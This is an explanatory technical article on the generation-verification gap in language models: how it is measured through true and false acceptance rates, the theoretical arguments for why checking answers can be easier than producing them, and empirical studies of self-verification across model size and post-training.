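# Measured generation-verification gaps in language models

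## What a generation-verification gap is and how it is measured

A language model that can answer a question can usually also judge answers to it, and may be better at one than the other. The generation-verification gap is the rise in average correctness from using a verifier's judgments to choose which of a model's answers to keep or favour. The verifier may be the same model, another model, a program or a person. Developers rely on this gap when they sample many answers and return one, or when they train a model on answers it rated highly itself. People who hope to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves rely on something similar, since they will have to check work they could not have produced.

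*Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the measure with a school math problem. Weng earns 12 dollars an hour and babysat for 50 minutes, so she earned 10 dollars. A model, the generator, answers the problem five times and gets 10 dollars three times, so its accuracy is 60%. One wrong answer treats 50 minutes as half an hour and gets 6 dollars. The other makes the same mistake, adds an invented bonus and gets 8 dollars. A verifier then marks each answer as correct or incorrect. It accepts two of the right answers and the 8-dollar answer, and rejects the third right answer and the 6-dollar answer. Two of the three accepted answers are correct, or 66.7%. The gap is the difference between this and the generator's accuracy, or 6.7 percentage points.

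This verifier judges only three out of five answers correctly, which is no better than the generator's own accuracy. Filtering with it still helps, even though it rejects a correct answer.

### Sampling and judging

Sampling an answer means having the model generate one with some randomness, which a setting called temperature controls. Without randomness, every answer to a question is the same, so a verifier has nothing to choose between. Song and colleagues sampled 128 answers to each question at a temperature of 0.7.

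Ground truth is the experimenter's standard of correctness, which is not shown to the verifier. Most benchmarks compare a response's final answer with a known one, while solutions to puzzles such as Sudoku are checked against the rules. When only the final answer is compared, a response that reaches the right answer by bad reasoning still counts as correct.

Verdicts come in several forms. For a multiple-choice verdict, the experimenter asks the model to label an answer and measures the probability it gives to "Correct" versus "Incorrect". For a chain-of-thought verdict, the model writes out its reasoning before giving a yes or no, or a mark out of ten. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) used this form in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, with a prompt that casts the model as a teacher marking a student's answer. A verdict can also come from a reward model, which is a separate model trained,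 often on human ratings, to score answers. Iyengar (2026) also counts unit tests for code and majority votes among verifiers in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*.

Turning a verifier's score into a verdict requires a threshold, and lowering the threshold accepts more right answers but also more wrong ones. A measured gap therefore depends on the generator, the verifier, how the verifier is asked, and the threshold. Song and colleagues measured gaps from minus 5.6 to plus 3.2 points for one mid-sized model on school arithmetic, depending on the last two factors.

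### The gap, the relative gap and verifier gain

For a question x, write p(x) for the chance that a sampled answer is correct, and q(x) for the same chance after the verifier has done its work. Then:

gap = average over questions of [q(x) − p(x)]

relative gap = average over questions of [q(x) − p(x)] / [1 − p(x)]

In the babysitting example, the verifier filtered the answers, keeping those it accepted and discarding the rest. This gives each answer a weight of 0 or 1. More generally, the verifier's score can set each answer's weight. Reinforcement learning on these scores does this, making well-rated answers more probable without eliminating the rest.

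The relative gap is the improvement divided by the largest improvement possible. A generator that is right 99% of the time can gain at most one percentage point, and its remaining errors are probably subtle, so a small improvement may reflect excellent checking. For Weng's wages, the largest possible improvement was 40 points and the relative gap is one sixth.

Questions that the generator almost always answers correctly can dominate the relative gap, which divides each question's gap by its room for improvement before averaging. Suppose filtering raises accuracy on one question from 90% to 95% and leaves another at 10%. The average gap is 2.5 percentage points, and the relative gap is 25%, the average of one half and zero. Dividing the average gap by the average room for improvement would instead give 5%.

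Lu and colleagues report a related quantity called verifier gain, which is the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the generator's accuracy, computed over a whole test set. They use it to predict how much accuracy improves when a system keeps sampling until the verifier accepts an answer. Estimating the gain takes only one round of verdicts. They tested the prediction by running the resampling for 144 pairings of generator and verifier, and the correlation between predicted and actual improvement grew as they raised the limit from three attempts to ten.

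### When filtering helps

Three numbers fix the outcome for a verifier that says yes or no. Let p be the generator's accuracy, T the true acceptance rate (the share of correct answers that the verifier accepts) and F the false acceptance rate (the share of wrong answers that it accepts). Out of all sampled answers, a fraction pT is correct and accepted, and a fraction (1 − p)F is wrong and accepted. The share of accepted answers that are correct is therefore

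pT / (pT + (1 − p)F).

Subtracting p and simplifying gives the gain:

p(1 − p)(T − F) / (pT + (1 − p)F).

If the generator is sometimes right and sometimes wrong, and the verifier accepts some answers, every factor except T − F is positive, so the gain is positive exactly when T exceeds F. The verifier does not have to be more accurate than the generator, or even good. Weng's verifier, for example, meets this condition with T = 2/3 and F = 1/2.

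The same result is easier to use in terms of odds. Filtering multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by T/F. A verifier with T = 0.9 and F = 0.3 triples them, whatever the generator, but what a tripling is worth depends a good deal on the starting point:

| Generator accuracy | Accepted answers that are correct | Gain in points | Gain as a share of the room left | Verifier's own accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
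| 5% | 13.6% | 8.6 | 9% | 71% |
| 50% | 75% | 25 | 50% | 80% |
| 90% | 96.4% | 6.4 | 64% | 88% |

In the bottom row, the verifier is useful even though it judges only 88% of answers correctly and the generator gets 90% right. Out of 1,000 answers, 900 are right and 100 are wrong. The verifier accepts 810 of the right answers and 30 of the wrong ones, which raises the share of correct answers from 90% to 96%. Its 90 mistaken rejections lower its accuracy, but the user can make up for them with some extra sampling. When the generator is only 5% accurate, the verifier nearly triples the share of correct answers, but six out of seven accepted answers are still wrong.

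T and F are the same in every row of the table, but the relative gap, which is the gain as a share of the room left for improvement, rises from 9% to 64%. A relative gap that rises as generators improve therefore does not by itself prove that verification has improved.

In practice, T and F change with the generator. In the 2025 paper *Variation in Verification*, the verifier Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of a small Llama model's wrong solutions to math problems but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B, so F rose from 0.32 to 0.83. Both rates therefore have to be measured for each pairing of verifier and generator.

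All these figures also assume that sampling continues until the verifier accepts an answer. Iyengar shows that with N samples, and a random choice among the accepted ones, the success rate is the share of accepted answers that are correct times the chance that the verifier accepts at least one of the N. With the verifier from the table and a generator that is correct 50% of the time, the success rate is 45% for one sample, 63% for two and 74% for five, if accepting none counts as a failure.

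Calculating T and F over a whole test set can also show a gap that doesn't exist on any single question. Suppose the generator gets an easy question right 90% of the time and a hard one right 10% of the time. The verifier accepts 80% of answers to the easy question and 20% of answers to the hard one, whether they are right or wrong. It can't tell right answers from wrong ones on either question, so the gap on each is zero. But when the answers are pooled, 74% of the accepted ones are correct, against 50% for the generator. This 24-point verifier gain arises only because the verifier accepts more answers to the easy question, so it doesn't help a user who needs both questions answered.

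Real verifiers do this to some extent. On a software-engineering benchmark, Iyengar found that a task's average verifier score rises with how often the generator solves the task (a correlation of 0.59). The chance that a correct candidate outscores a wrong one was 0.79 when candidates from all tasks were pooled and 0.75 within a single task. The difference is modest, but it means that a gain from one paper and a gap from another are not quite comparable. The correlation that Lu and colleagues found does not settle whether they are, since it would be the same if every predicted gain were too high by the same amount.

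Papers also use the term "generation-verification gap" for different quantities. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) defines it as the share of questions with at least one correct answer among the samples, minus the share on which the verifier picks a correct one. A larger gap is worse under this definition, because it means the verifier missed an available correct answer on more questions. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) uses a definition closer to the one here, in which the gap is positive when picking an answer from a set, for instance by majority vote, is more accurate than generating a single answer.

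### Two mistakes in reading the results

Many comparisons put verification and generation results side by side, even though guessing produces very different results on the two tests. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, asked OpenAI's GPT 5.4 about basketball games from around 2013. The model produced the right final score 50% of the time. When shown a score, it accepted the right one 80% of the time and rejected an altered one 88% of the time, for a balanced accuracy (the average of the two rates) of 84%. The 34-point difference between verification and generation is misleading because random guessing would get 50% on the yes-or-no test and almost nothing on the other.

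Davidson and colleagues correct for this by subtracting what a verifier would get by always giving the more likely verdict. Here that leaves 34 points out of a possible 50, or 68 on a scale of 100. The model still seems to recognise scores better than it recalls them, but the gap is smaller than in the raw numbers. The size of the gap also depends on who chose the wrong candidates. Davidson and colleagues point out that "Banana" is much easier to reject than "London" as the capital of France.

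Guessing can also inflate a verifier's measured accuracy. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, note that a verifier that labels every answer correct is right 70% of the time if the generator is 70% accurate. A verifier that can judge only 60% of answers and guesses at random on the rest reaches 80%. They therefore score graders with Scott's π, which discounts the agreement expected by chance. In a separate comparison of verification with generation, they used a stricter test, which gives a model credit for a question only if it accepts the right option and rejects every wrong one, with each option shown separately. Guessing rarely succeeds on this test, and verification and generation accuracy were close on two benchmarks, with smaller models somewhat worse at verifying.

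This does not rule out a gap that could be exploited. With ten options, a verifier that judges each one correctly 90% of the time, independently, would pass the strict test on only 35% of questions, yet it would be very useful as a filter. To find out whether filtering helps, balanced accuracy should be compared with 50%. It exceeds 50% exactly when T exceeds F, regardless of the generator's accuracy.

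The other common mistake is to assume that a model that can judge answers from elsewhere can also judge its own. A model can sometimes rule out supplied wrong answers without knowing the question. Chandak and colleagues trained a small model to pick the right option on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, without showing it the questions, and it scored 41%, where chance is about 10%. Supplying a right answer is also a problem, because the model's own samples may not contain one.

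Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, built a test that avoids both mistakes. A model samples several answers to a question. Its generation score is the score of one answer drawn at random, and its discrimination score is the score of the answer it picks as best from the same set. Both scores have the same minimum and maximum. In 54 of 56 experiments, the picked answer was not significantly better than the random one. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and failing to find a significant difference is weak evidence that none exists, but the design is still good.

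There is also direct evidence that models have unusual difficulty catching their own errors. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gave six fairly small models questions about medical images. When the models judged their own answers (self-verification), they accepted 71% of the wrong ones on average. A rate that high could simply mean that the errors would convince any verifier. *Hard2Verify* (2025), which tests how well models check the steps of difficult mathematical solutions, contains such a case. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the fewest wrong steps in its own solutions, but GPT-5 also did worst on Gemini's solutions.

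Jin and colleagues separated the two explanations by having every model judge the wrong answers of all six, without labels showing which model wrote them. After adjusting for how lenient each verifier was and how convincing each generator's errors were, they found that the odds of accepting a wrong answer were between 2.3 and 8.5 times higher when it was the verifier's own. A verifier that accepts half of a comparable model's wrong answers would therefore accept between 70% and 90% of its own. If T is 0.9, the upper end of that range eliminates the gain from filtering.

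But T may also rise. In *Hard2Verify*, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 93% of the correct steps in its own solutions and 85% of those in GPT-5's. So the net effect has to be measured on the model's own answers. It may even depend on where the answer appears. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that most models often fail to correct errors in their own output, even though they catch the same errors when they come from an external source.

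## When theory says checking should be easier than producing

Many researchers expect models to judge answers better than they produce them, even though models often miss their own errors. These researchers' reasons come from computer science, statistics and the psychology of memory, and each applies to different tasks.

### The cost of search

In a network of 17 points, with lines joining some pairs of them, each point must be given one of three colours so that no line joins two points of the same colour. Checking a proposed colouring means comparing the colours at the two ends of each line, and there might be 24 lines. Finding a valid colouring means searching among about 129 million possibilities. Good programs skip most of them, but nobody knows a method that stays fast on every network as networks grow.

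This problem belongs to a class called NP. A yes-or-no problem is in NP if every "yes" has evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Here the question is whether a valid colouring exists, and the colouring is the evidence. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve from scratch in polynomial time. Most experts believe that P and NP differ, which would mean that some answers are far harder to find than to check. The News International's *AI and P vs NP problem* (2026) still listed the question as unsolved in late November.

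Checking is now proven to be easier than producing for one everyday computation, multiplying two tables of numbers. OpenAI showed in November 2026 that multiplying two n-by-n tables takes roughly n^2.25 arithmetic steps and no fewer, a result that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, found more shocking than the exact value. Checking a product takes only about n² steps, by multiplying both sides of the claimed equation by a random list of zeros and ones and comparing the results. A wrong product fails this test at least half the time, so its chance of passing twenty rounds is at most about one in a million. The gap is modest, about a factor of ten for tables with 10,000 rows if one ignores constants.

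A verifier can always serve as a generator by testing candidates until one passes. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) therefore attributes the gap to the effort of searching, and predicts that it will be largest in creative work, where an answer has to be new as well as good. The gap should be small where search takes little effort. Jason Wei's example in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* is adding two 900-digit numbers, where checking the sum takes about as much work as computing it.

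Whether checking is easier than producing also depends on how many correct answers a question has. If there is only one, anyone who can produce it can check a candidate by solving the question and comparing, so Chandak and colleagues conclude that producing is at least as hard as checking. With many correct answers, checking can be harder. They compare this to darts, where a bigger board is easier to hit but its exact edge may still be difficult to trace.

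Checking by solving again is less reliable when the solver makes mistakes. If a model gets a question right 60% of the time, this method has a true acceptance rate T of 0.6. The false acceptance rate F is the chance of repeating the same mistake, which is near zero if the mistakes are scattered and 0.4 if they are always the same. If the model gives the same wrong answer 60% of the time and the right answer otherwise, T is 0.4 and F is 0.6, so filtering lowers accuracy.

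P ≠ NP, if true, is a fact about the best possible algorithm on the hardest inputs as they grow without limit. It would imply very little about a particular model working on puzzles of ordinary size with a fixed reasoning budget. *Asking LLMs to Verify First is Almost Free Lunch* (2025) nevertheless assumes that models find checking easier, on the grounds that most people believe P ≠ NP and models are aligned with most people. But believing P ≠ NP doesn't make a model good at checking.

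Stechly, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023) argued in *GPT-4 Doesn't Know It's Wrong* that if a model works by something like approximate retrieval, the complexity of the problem should be irrelevant. They gave GPT-4 100 colouring puzzles with 10 to 17 points, and it solved 16. They also showed it 500 colourings, of which 118 were correct. It accepted 5 of the correct ones and 25 of the wrong ones, so T was about 4% and F about 7%. When GPT-4 criticised its own attempts and tried again, it produced a correct colouring for 40 puzzles at some point, but recognised none of them as correct and finished with one puzzle solved. Models are far better now, but the example shows that a model can fail at a check that is trivial for a program.

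### Recognition and recall

People often recognise a name that they could not have recalled. Davidson and colleagues trace the expectation that facts are easier to check than to produce to this observation, and to psychological models in which recall and recognition use partly separate mechanisms. They add that a language model chooses between only a few words when it gives a yes-or-no verdict, but has to get a whole sequence right when it generates an answer.

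The analogy also suggests that recognition should help a model less in catching its own wrong answers than in catching those from another source. People recognize answers partly by familiarity, and wrong answers can be familiar. Similarly, a model's own wrong answers are ones to which it assigns high probability.

### A boundary or a whole distribution

The statistical argument is that learning to separate right answers from wrong ones can take less data than learning how likely every possible answer is. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove a related result. They turn a base model, one trained only to predict text, into a judge that accepts any statement whose probability exceeds 1/E, where E is the number of plausible wrong statements. They test the judge on an equal mix of correct statements and random wrong ones. With V for the number of correct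 statements and δ for a measure of the model's miscalibration,

generation error ≥ 2 × judging error − V/E − δ.

The last two terms are small if wrong statements far outnumber correct ones and the model is well calibrated. A judging error of 10% then implies that at least about 20% of what the model generates is wrong.

The factor of two mostly corrects for the advantage that guessing has on yes-or-no questions, rather than showing a gap between generating and judging. After that correction, the theorem shows only that generating is at least as hard as judging. It also doesn't guarantee that filtering will help, because its wrong statements are random, not the model's own mistakes.

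Under different assumptions, checking can be harder than generating. In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) study a checker that sees an endless stream of true statements and must eventually determine whether a model ever states falsehoods. They prove that this is as hard as identifying the exact set of truths, which is usually impossible, while generating new truths in the same setting is always possible. Suppose that every whole number is a true statement except possibly one. A generator that names ever larger numbers makes at most one mistake. But a checker judging a model that names every number can never tell whether a number missing from the stream is false or just hasn't appeared yet. Detection becomes possible if the checker also gets labelled examples of false statements, and reward models do train on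 bad answers as well as good ones.

### Why a simple verifier can help train a complicated policy

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, use the statistical argument to explain why reinforcement learning from human feedback tends to work better than a shorter method. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers collect comparisons between pairs of answers, train a reward model on them, and then train the policy, the model that writes the answers, to earn high rewards. The shorter method trains the policy directly on the comparisons. The longer method's advantage is puzzling because the reward model contains no information that was not already in the comparisons. Swamy and colleagues prove that both methods reach the same policy if training is perfect and the reward models and policies can represent the same functions.

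Their explanation is that the reward is often a simpler function than the policy that maximises it. The criteria for a good summary may be fairly simple, while a policy has to specify the next word after every possible beginning. Neural networks tend to need fewer examples to learn simpler functions, so a limited set of comparisons may be enough to learn the reward but not the policy. Reinforcement learning then uses computation to find a policy that maximises the learned reward. In effect, it searches only among policies that are best for some simple reward, while direct training has to search among all policies.

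Swamy and colleagues tested this on summarisation, using the same starting model, comparisons and optimiser for both methods. In the longer method, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and the policy trained on the best and worst. With GPT-4o as the judge, this method's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher than that of direct training. They also used the policy as a judge by adding up the log-probabilities it gave each word. The policy predicted held-out preferences less accurately than a reward model trained on the same data, which is fairly direct evidence that a reward model is easier to learn than a policy.

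They then tried to make the advantage disappear. When summaries were only two words long and took almost no planning to write, the longer method gained about one point. It gained nothing when the reward was word overlap with a human reference summary. A verifier can apply that standard only if it has learned the reference, in which case it could simply generate the reference itself. The first result supports the explanation well, but the second is harder to interpret, because a reward model that had failed to learn the references would also have produced no gain.

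### A program that halts

John Wentworth objects to the argument from NP in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*. NP is by definition the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, so P ≠ NP would show only that checking is easier than finding among these problems, not that checking is easy in general.

His counterexample is the task of writing a program that halts. Generation is trivial, since a program that prints a word and stops will do, but verification is impossible in general. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program halts. If such a procedure existed, one could write a program that applies it to the program's own code and then does the opposite of what it predicts, so the prediction would be wrong.

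Part of the disagreement in the comments is about whether generation means solving a given problem or producing any example that has some property. One commenter notes that for a given yes-or-no problem, checking can't be harder than solving, because a verifier can ignore the evidence and solve the problem itself. Wentworth's generator can choose an easy example, but his verifier has to check whatever example it is given.

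Another reply is that a verifier can reject whatever it cannot verify. One commenter gives the example of asking for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. If the pile is so close to six inches that only precise instruments could measure the difference, the person can ask for a taller one. Likewise, someone who receives a program they can't understand can send it back. A verifier could run each program for a million steps and accept only those that stop. It would never accept a program that runs forever, so F would be zero, and T would be positive as long as some of the programs stop in time. Turing's theorem rules out a verifier that judges every program correctly, but filtering only requires T to be greater than F.

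Commenters also point out that a user needs to judge only the instance at hand. The theorem rules out a single method for all programs but doesn't determine how hard any one program is to check. Still, single instances can be hard. Multiplying two large primes is easy, but confirming that a large number is the product of exactly two primes can require factoring it. The check becomes easy if the generator supplies the primes. Similarly, the newsletter Computer Things notes that one can check a claim that a program halts within N steps by running it for N steps, although N may be enormous.

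Wentworth answers that refusing borderline cases is not enough against an adversary, who looks for cases that fool both the person and the verifier. He adds that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because reviewers may miss things. His critic replies that a flaw is usually easy to confirm once someone points it out. This dispute matters most for checking alignment, but it also applies to everyday tasks. Wei remarks that fact-checking every statement in an essay may take longer than writing it.

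### Predictions for language models

Fixing the number of steps a model can take makes the search argument testable. Suppose checking a problem of size n takes n steps and solving it takes 2^n. With 1,000 steps, a model can solve problems up to about size 10 and check them up to size 1,000. With a million steps, it can solve up to about size 20 and check up to a million. A stronger model would therefore show no gap on small problems where a weaker one did, but there would be a wider range of sizes it could check but not solve. This assumes the model uses its steps well, which GPT-4 did not.

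For memorized facts, the gap follows a different pattern, opening and then closing as the model sees each fact more often. Swamy and colleagues expect the gap they describe to vanish with unlimited data and to widen on tasks that need longer planning. The size of the reward model made little difference in their experiments, so their account predicts little about the effect of verifier size.

| Argument | Where to expect a gap | Where to expect little or none | As models improve |
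|---|---|---|---|
| Search is costly | Puzzles with quick checks | Long sums, where checking repeats the work | Closes on a fixed test, persists on harder problems |
| Recognition is easier than recall | Facts seen a few times | Facts never seen, or known well | Moves to rarer facts |
| Simple rewards are easier to learn | Long answers with a simple standard | Very short answers, or standards that contain the answer | Shrinks with more data, widens with longer planning |
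| Wentworth's objection | Tasks where the verifier can refuse hard cases | Claims about every possible input | Shrinks if generators learn to fool the verifier |

The raw gap on a fixed test has to shrink once the generator is nearly always right, whichever argument is correct. To tell the arguments apart, experimenters have to vary the difficulty of the problems, how often the model has seen the facts, or the length of the answers, while keeping the generator's accuracy roughly constant.

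## How the gap changes with the size and training of the models

The first attempts to exploit the gap went badly. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked models to review and revise their own reasoning without outside feedback. The models struggled to fix their mistakes, and *Are You Sure?* (2023), a study of how models react when users challenge them, reports that their performance fell. In the same year, GPT-4 did worse on colouring puzzles after criticising its own attempts.

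If a model makes one new attempt at each question whose answer it rejects, and the new attempts are as accurate as the old ones, its accuracy on a question changes by p(1 − p)(T − F), where, as before, p is the generator's accuracy, T is the true acceptance rate and F is the false acceptance rate. A fall in accuracy therefore means either that the model rejected right answers at a higher rate than wrong ones, or that its revisions were worse than new attempts would have been.

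Three later studies compared many models under controlled conditions, and their main results seem to conflict. One found that self-verification helps more as models grow. Another found that the strongest models gain almost nothing from it. The third found that verification helps most when the generator is mediocre.

### More pretraining

Song and colleagues tested base models so that later training would not affect the comparison. The models came from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families and had up to 72 billion (72B) parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Each model answered 1,320 school arithmetic questions from the GSM8K benchmark and 5,000 competition problems from MATH. It answered every question 128 times and judged each answer once.

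With nearly every form of verdict, the smallest models, including Qwen-2 0.5B and Llama-2 7B, gained nothing, although they got some questions right. Song and colleagues think that a model needs a minimum ability to follow instructions and reason before it can judge answers. Above that level, when models reasoned first and then gave a mark out of ten, the relative gap rose steadily with pretraining compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in initial training. Song and colleagues conjecture that the rise is linear in the logarithm of compute, so that each doubling adds about the same amount, with a different slope for each model family. The absolute gap did not rise steadily with compute.

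This line does not prove that larger models are better judges, because the relative gap rises as generators improve even when the verifier stays the same. To separate the two roles, Song and colleagues had models of different sizes check each other. These are the gaps in percentage points for Qwen-2 on GSM8K, with marks out of ten:

| Generator | 0.5B verifier | 1.5B verifier | 7B verifier | 72B verifier |
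|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | +0.6 | +2.4 | +5.1 | +21.6 |
| 1.5B | +0.1 | +2.8 | +3.8 | +15.1 |
| 7B | −1.4 | +1.6 | +2.0 | +5.3 |
| 72B | −3.1 | +0.7 | +1.0 | +2.3 |

Each row has a single generator, and the gap rises from left to right in all four, so larger verifiers are better. Within each column, the gap falls as the generator gets larger, with one small exception. This is partly because larger generators make fewer mistakes, which leaves less room for improvement. But that could only shrink the gap to zero, and accuracy drops by 3.1 points when the 0.5B model filters the 72B model's answers, because on balance the smaller model accepts wrong answers more readily than right ones.

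On the diagonal, each model verifies its own outputs, so the verifier and the generator grow together. Above 0.5B, the gap barely changes (2.8, 2.0 and 2.3 points) because the verifier improves but the generator makes fewer errors to catch. In the Llama-2 family, the gap rises from 0.3 points at 7B to 1.0 at 13B and 3.4 at 70B, because the outputs of larger generators were hardly more difficult to check. The absolute self-verification gap can therefore rise or fall with model size.

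The gap also depends on the form of the verdict. With multiple-choice verdicts, some 14B and 32B models had gaps of zero or below, yet Qwen-2 0.5B gained 3.4 points from checking its own answers. When it checked the 7B model's answers, it added 4.9 points, slightly more than the 7B model added by checking its own. Small models therefore tend to show no gap, but there are exceptions. Song and colleagues limited responses to 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), which leaves little space for the long reasoning that newer models use.

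### Reasoning models as verifiers

Lu and colleagues allowed 8,192 tokens and included newer models. They tested 37 models, from 0.5B to 72B parameters, on nine benchmarks ranging from Sudoku to graduate-level science. Some of the models had undergone reasoning post-training, which trains a model to reason at length before answering, usually by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. These included the Qwen3 models and a group labelled DeepSeek, which consists of Qwen models trained on output from DeepSeek's reasoning model R1.

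Lu and colleagues compared how models verify their own answers, answers from other models in the same family, and answers from other families. For Qwen3 and DeepSeek, the verifier gain was close to zero on their own answers, somewhat larger within the family and largest across families. Among the 21 post-trained models, the more accurate ones did not gain more from checking their own answers. Compared with weaker models, they accepted more of the wrong answers that they or other models in their family produced, and slightly fewer of those from other families.

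Comparisons of base models with their post-trained versions show a similar pattern. Post-training raised accuracy by an average of 8.2 points for Qwen2.5 and 35.4 for Qwen3. It also made models in both families more likely to accept their own wrong answers and reduced their gain from self-verification, but it made them more useful as verifiers for other model families.

However, the comparison between families is confounded by the strength of the generators. A strong model's self-verification score comes from a single strong generator, while its cross-family score is an average over many generators, some of them tiny. Within the Qwen-2 family, the 72B verifier adds 21.6 points to the 0.5B generator's answers but 2.3 to its own. Some of the advantage of cross-family verification would therefore appear even if family made no difference.

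Similarity between models' solutions is better evidence. For 12 models, Lu and colleagues turned each solution into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured how closely the solutions of two models matched. The more a verifier's own solutions resembled the generator's, the more wrong answers it accepted and, across families, the smaller the gain. This measure may partly reflect the generator's strength, since two accurate models may resemble each other simply because both are usually right. But false acceptance also rose with similarity when Lu and colleagues measured it by the probability that the verifier assigned to the generator's text, minus that generator's average over all verifiers. The subtraction removes most of the differences between generators.

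It does not account for differences between verifiers, since a lenient verifier might also find most text probable. The study of medical images described earlier adjusted for both the generator and the verifier and still found that all six models favoured their own errors, although those models were small. Together, these results make it fairly likely that similarity itself causes some false acceptance. The size of the effect in large reasoning models is less clear.

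Lu and colleagues propose that reasoning models gain little from self-verification because they already check their work while solving. To test this, they searched the solutions for phrases such as "let me check", "wait" and "that's wrong". At least one appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of Llama3's and Qwen2.5's. Llama3 and Qwen2.5 also gained more from self-verification, which would explain why Song and colleagues, who worked with older models, found gaps where Lu and colleagues found almost none.

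The explanation is plausible, but the test is weak. The word "wait" doesn't prove that a model checked anything, and a model can check a step without announcing it. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites analyses in which most passages that look like self-checking had little effect on the final answer. The model families also differ in accuracy and in much of their training, so comparing two that check with two that don't cannot isolate the cause. Lu and colleagues also discarded outputs without a final answer in the required format. If long attempts at hard questions often ran out of tokens, the remaining answers would be to easier questions and contain fewer errors to catch. A stronger test would suppress one model's checking during generation and see whether the gap returned.

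### Difficult problems and convincing errors

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues examined T and F separately. They used GPT-4o and 14 open models, ranging from 2B to 72B parameters, each as both generator and verifier. Every model answered each of 4,444 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and verbal reasoning 64 times. The verifiers then judged eight of each generator's answers to each problem, four right and four wrong where possible. They measured a problem's difficulty by the models' average success rate on it.

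Verifiers recognised correct answers more often on easier problems, but their ability to reject wrong answers showed no clear trend with difficulty. This seems to be because verifiers often check an answer by solving the problem again, and they make more mistakes when the problem is hard. Zhou and colleagues had another model read the verifiers' reasoning, and it found a mistake of this kind in 39% of the cases where a verifier rejected a correct answer to a hard problem.

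As generators improved, T rose a little and F rose a lot, and the Qwen2.5-72B verifier described earlier was typical. The comparison used only problems on which every generator had made at least one mistake, so the stronger generators were not just failing on different questions. Weak models tended to contradict themselves or make visible slips. Strong models more often made one early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reasoned consistently from it.

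Models that were better at solving problems were generally better at verifying answers, and on problems of medium difficulty the relation was almost linear. On hard mathematics problems, however, the verifiers' balanced accuracy levelled off at about 65%. On easy problems, verification improved most steeply among verifiers that could already solve about 90% of them. A stronger verifier therefore helps most on problems of medium difficulty, where it can work out the answer and a weaker one can't.

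These patterns explain why mediocre generators gain most from verification. Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4o to verify responses from Gemma2-9B and Gemma2-27B on 181 moderately easy mathematics problems. Filtering reduced the larger model's lead from 10.3 points to 2.5, because the smaller model made more mistakes and GPT-4o caught more of them. For strong generators, using GPT-4o instead of the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B as the verifier made little difference, because neither caught many errors.

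### Two ways for a gap to close

The three studies mostly agree when the effects of the generator and the verifier are considered separately. A better verifier widens the gap and a better generator narrows it, both in Song and colleagues' grid and in Zhou and colleagues' results. When a model verifies its own answers, both abilities change at once, so the trend depends on which changes faster and on whether the gap is reported in points or relative to the remaining room for improvement.

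It is still unclear why the gap approaches zero when a strong model verifies its own outputs. The model may already check its work as it generates, or its remaining errors may have become harder for any verifier to detect. Either would produce the same result in a self-verification test, but the two have very different consequences.

If a generator is right 60% of the time and a verifier has T = 0.9 and F = 0.3, filtering raises accuracy to 82%. Suppose the model then learns to apply this check to its own drafts, rewriting each one until it passes. Its finished answers are 82% correct, but when asked to verify them, it repeats its earlier verdicts and accepts them all. T and F are then both 1, and the gap is zero. The benefit of checking remains, but it is already in the answers. A different verifier with the original T and F, whose mistakes are unrelated to the first verifier's, would still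 raise accuracy from 82% to 93%.

Suppose instead that better training raises the generator's accuracy to 82% and leaves only convincing errors, so that every available verifier accepts 85% of them. With T still at 0.9, filtering adds less than one point, whether the model checks its own answers or a different model does. Here a small gap means that the verifiers now catch few of the remaining errors.

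The high cross-family gains of reasoning models fit the first account, although many of the generators in those averages were weak. Good evidence also supports the second. Zhou and colleagues ran Qwen3 with the settings recommended for its non-thinking mode, in which it answers without reasoning at length first. Most verifiers still accepted its wrong answers. Extended self-checking while answering can't have made those errors hard to catch, although earlier training may have removed the obvious ones.

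Unit tests provide a cleaner case because they share no training with the generator. Iyengar reanalysed programs from 17 older models on the coding benchmark HumanEval, using the original tests as the verifier and an extended set of tests as ground truth. The share of wrong programs that passed the original tests rose from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o, and it tracked the models' accuracy almost perfectly (a rank correlation of 0.97). The original tests were the same for every model, so the increase shows that the more accurate models' errors were harder to detect with those tests.

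For verifiers that give a score, part of the effect may come from using a fixed threshold. Iyengar compared wrong answers from Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.1-8B on competition mathematics. At a fixed threshold, 16 of 19 reward models passed the larger model's wrong answers more often. When Iyengar reset the threshold for each generator so that 90% of its right answers passed, only 9 did. The larger model's answers scored higher whether right or wrong, and a stricter threshold cancelled the difference. Some of the rise in F that Zhou and colleagues measured could be a similar shift, since T also rose, but their verifiers gave only a yes or no, so there is no threshold to adjust.

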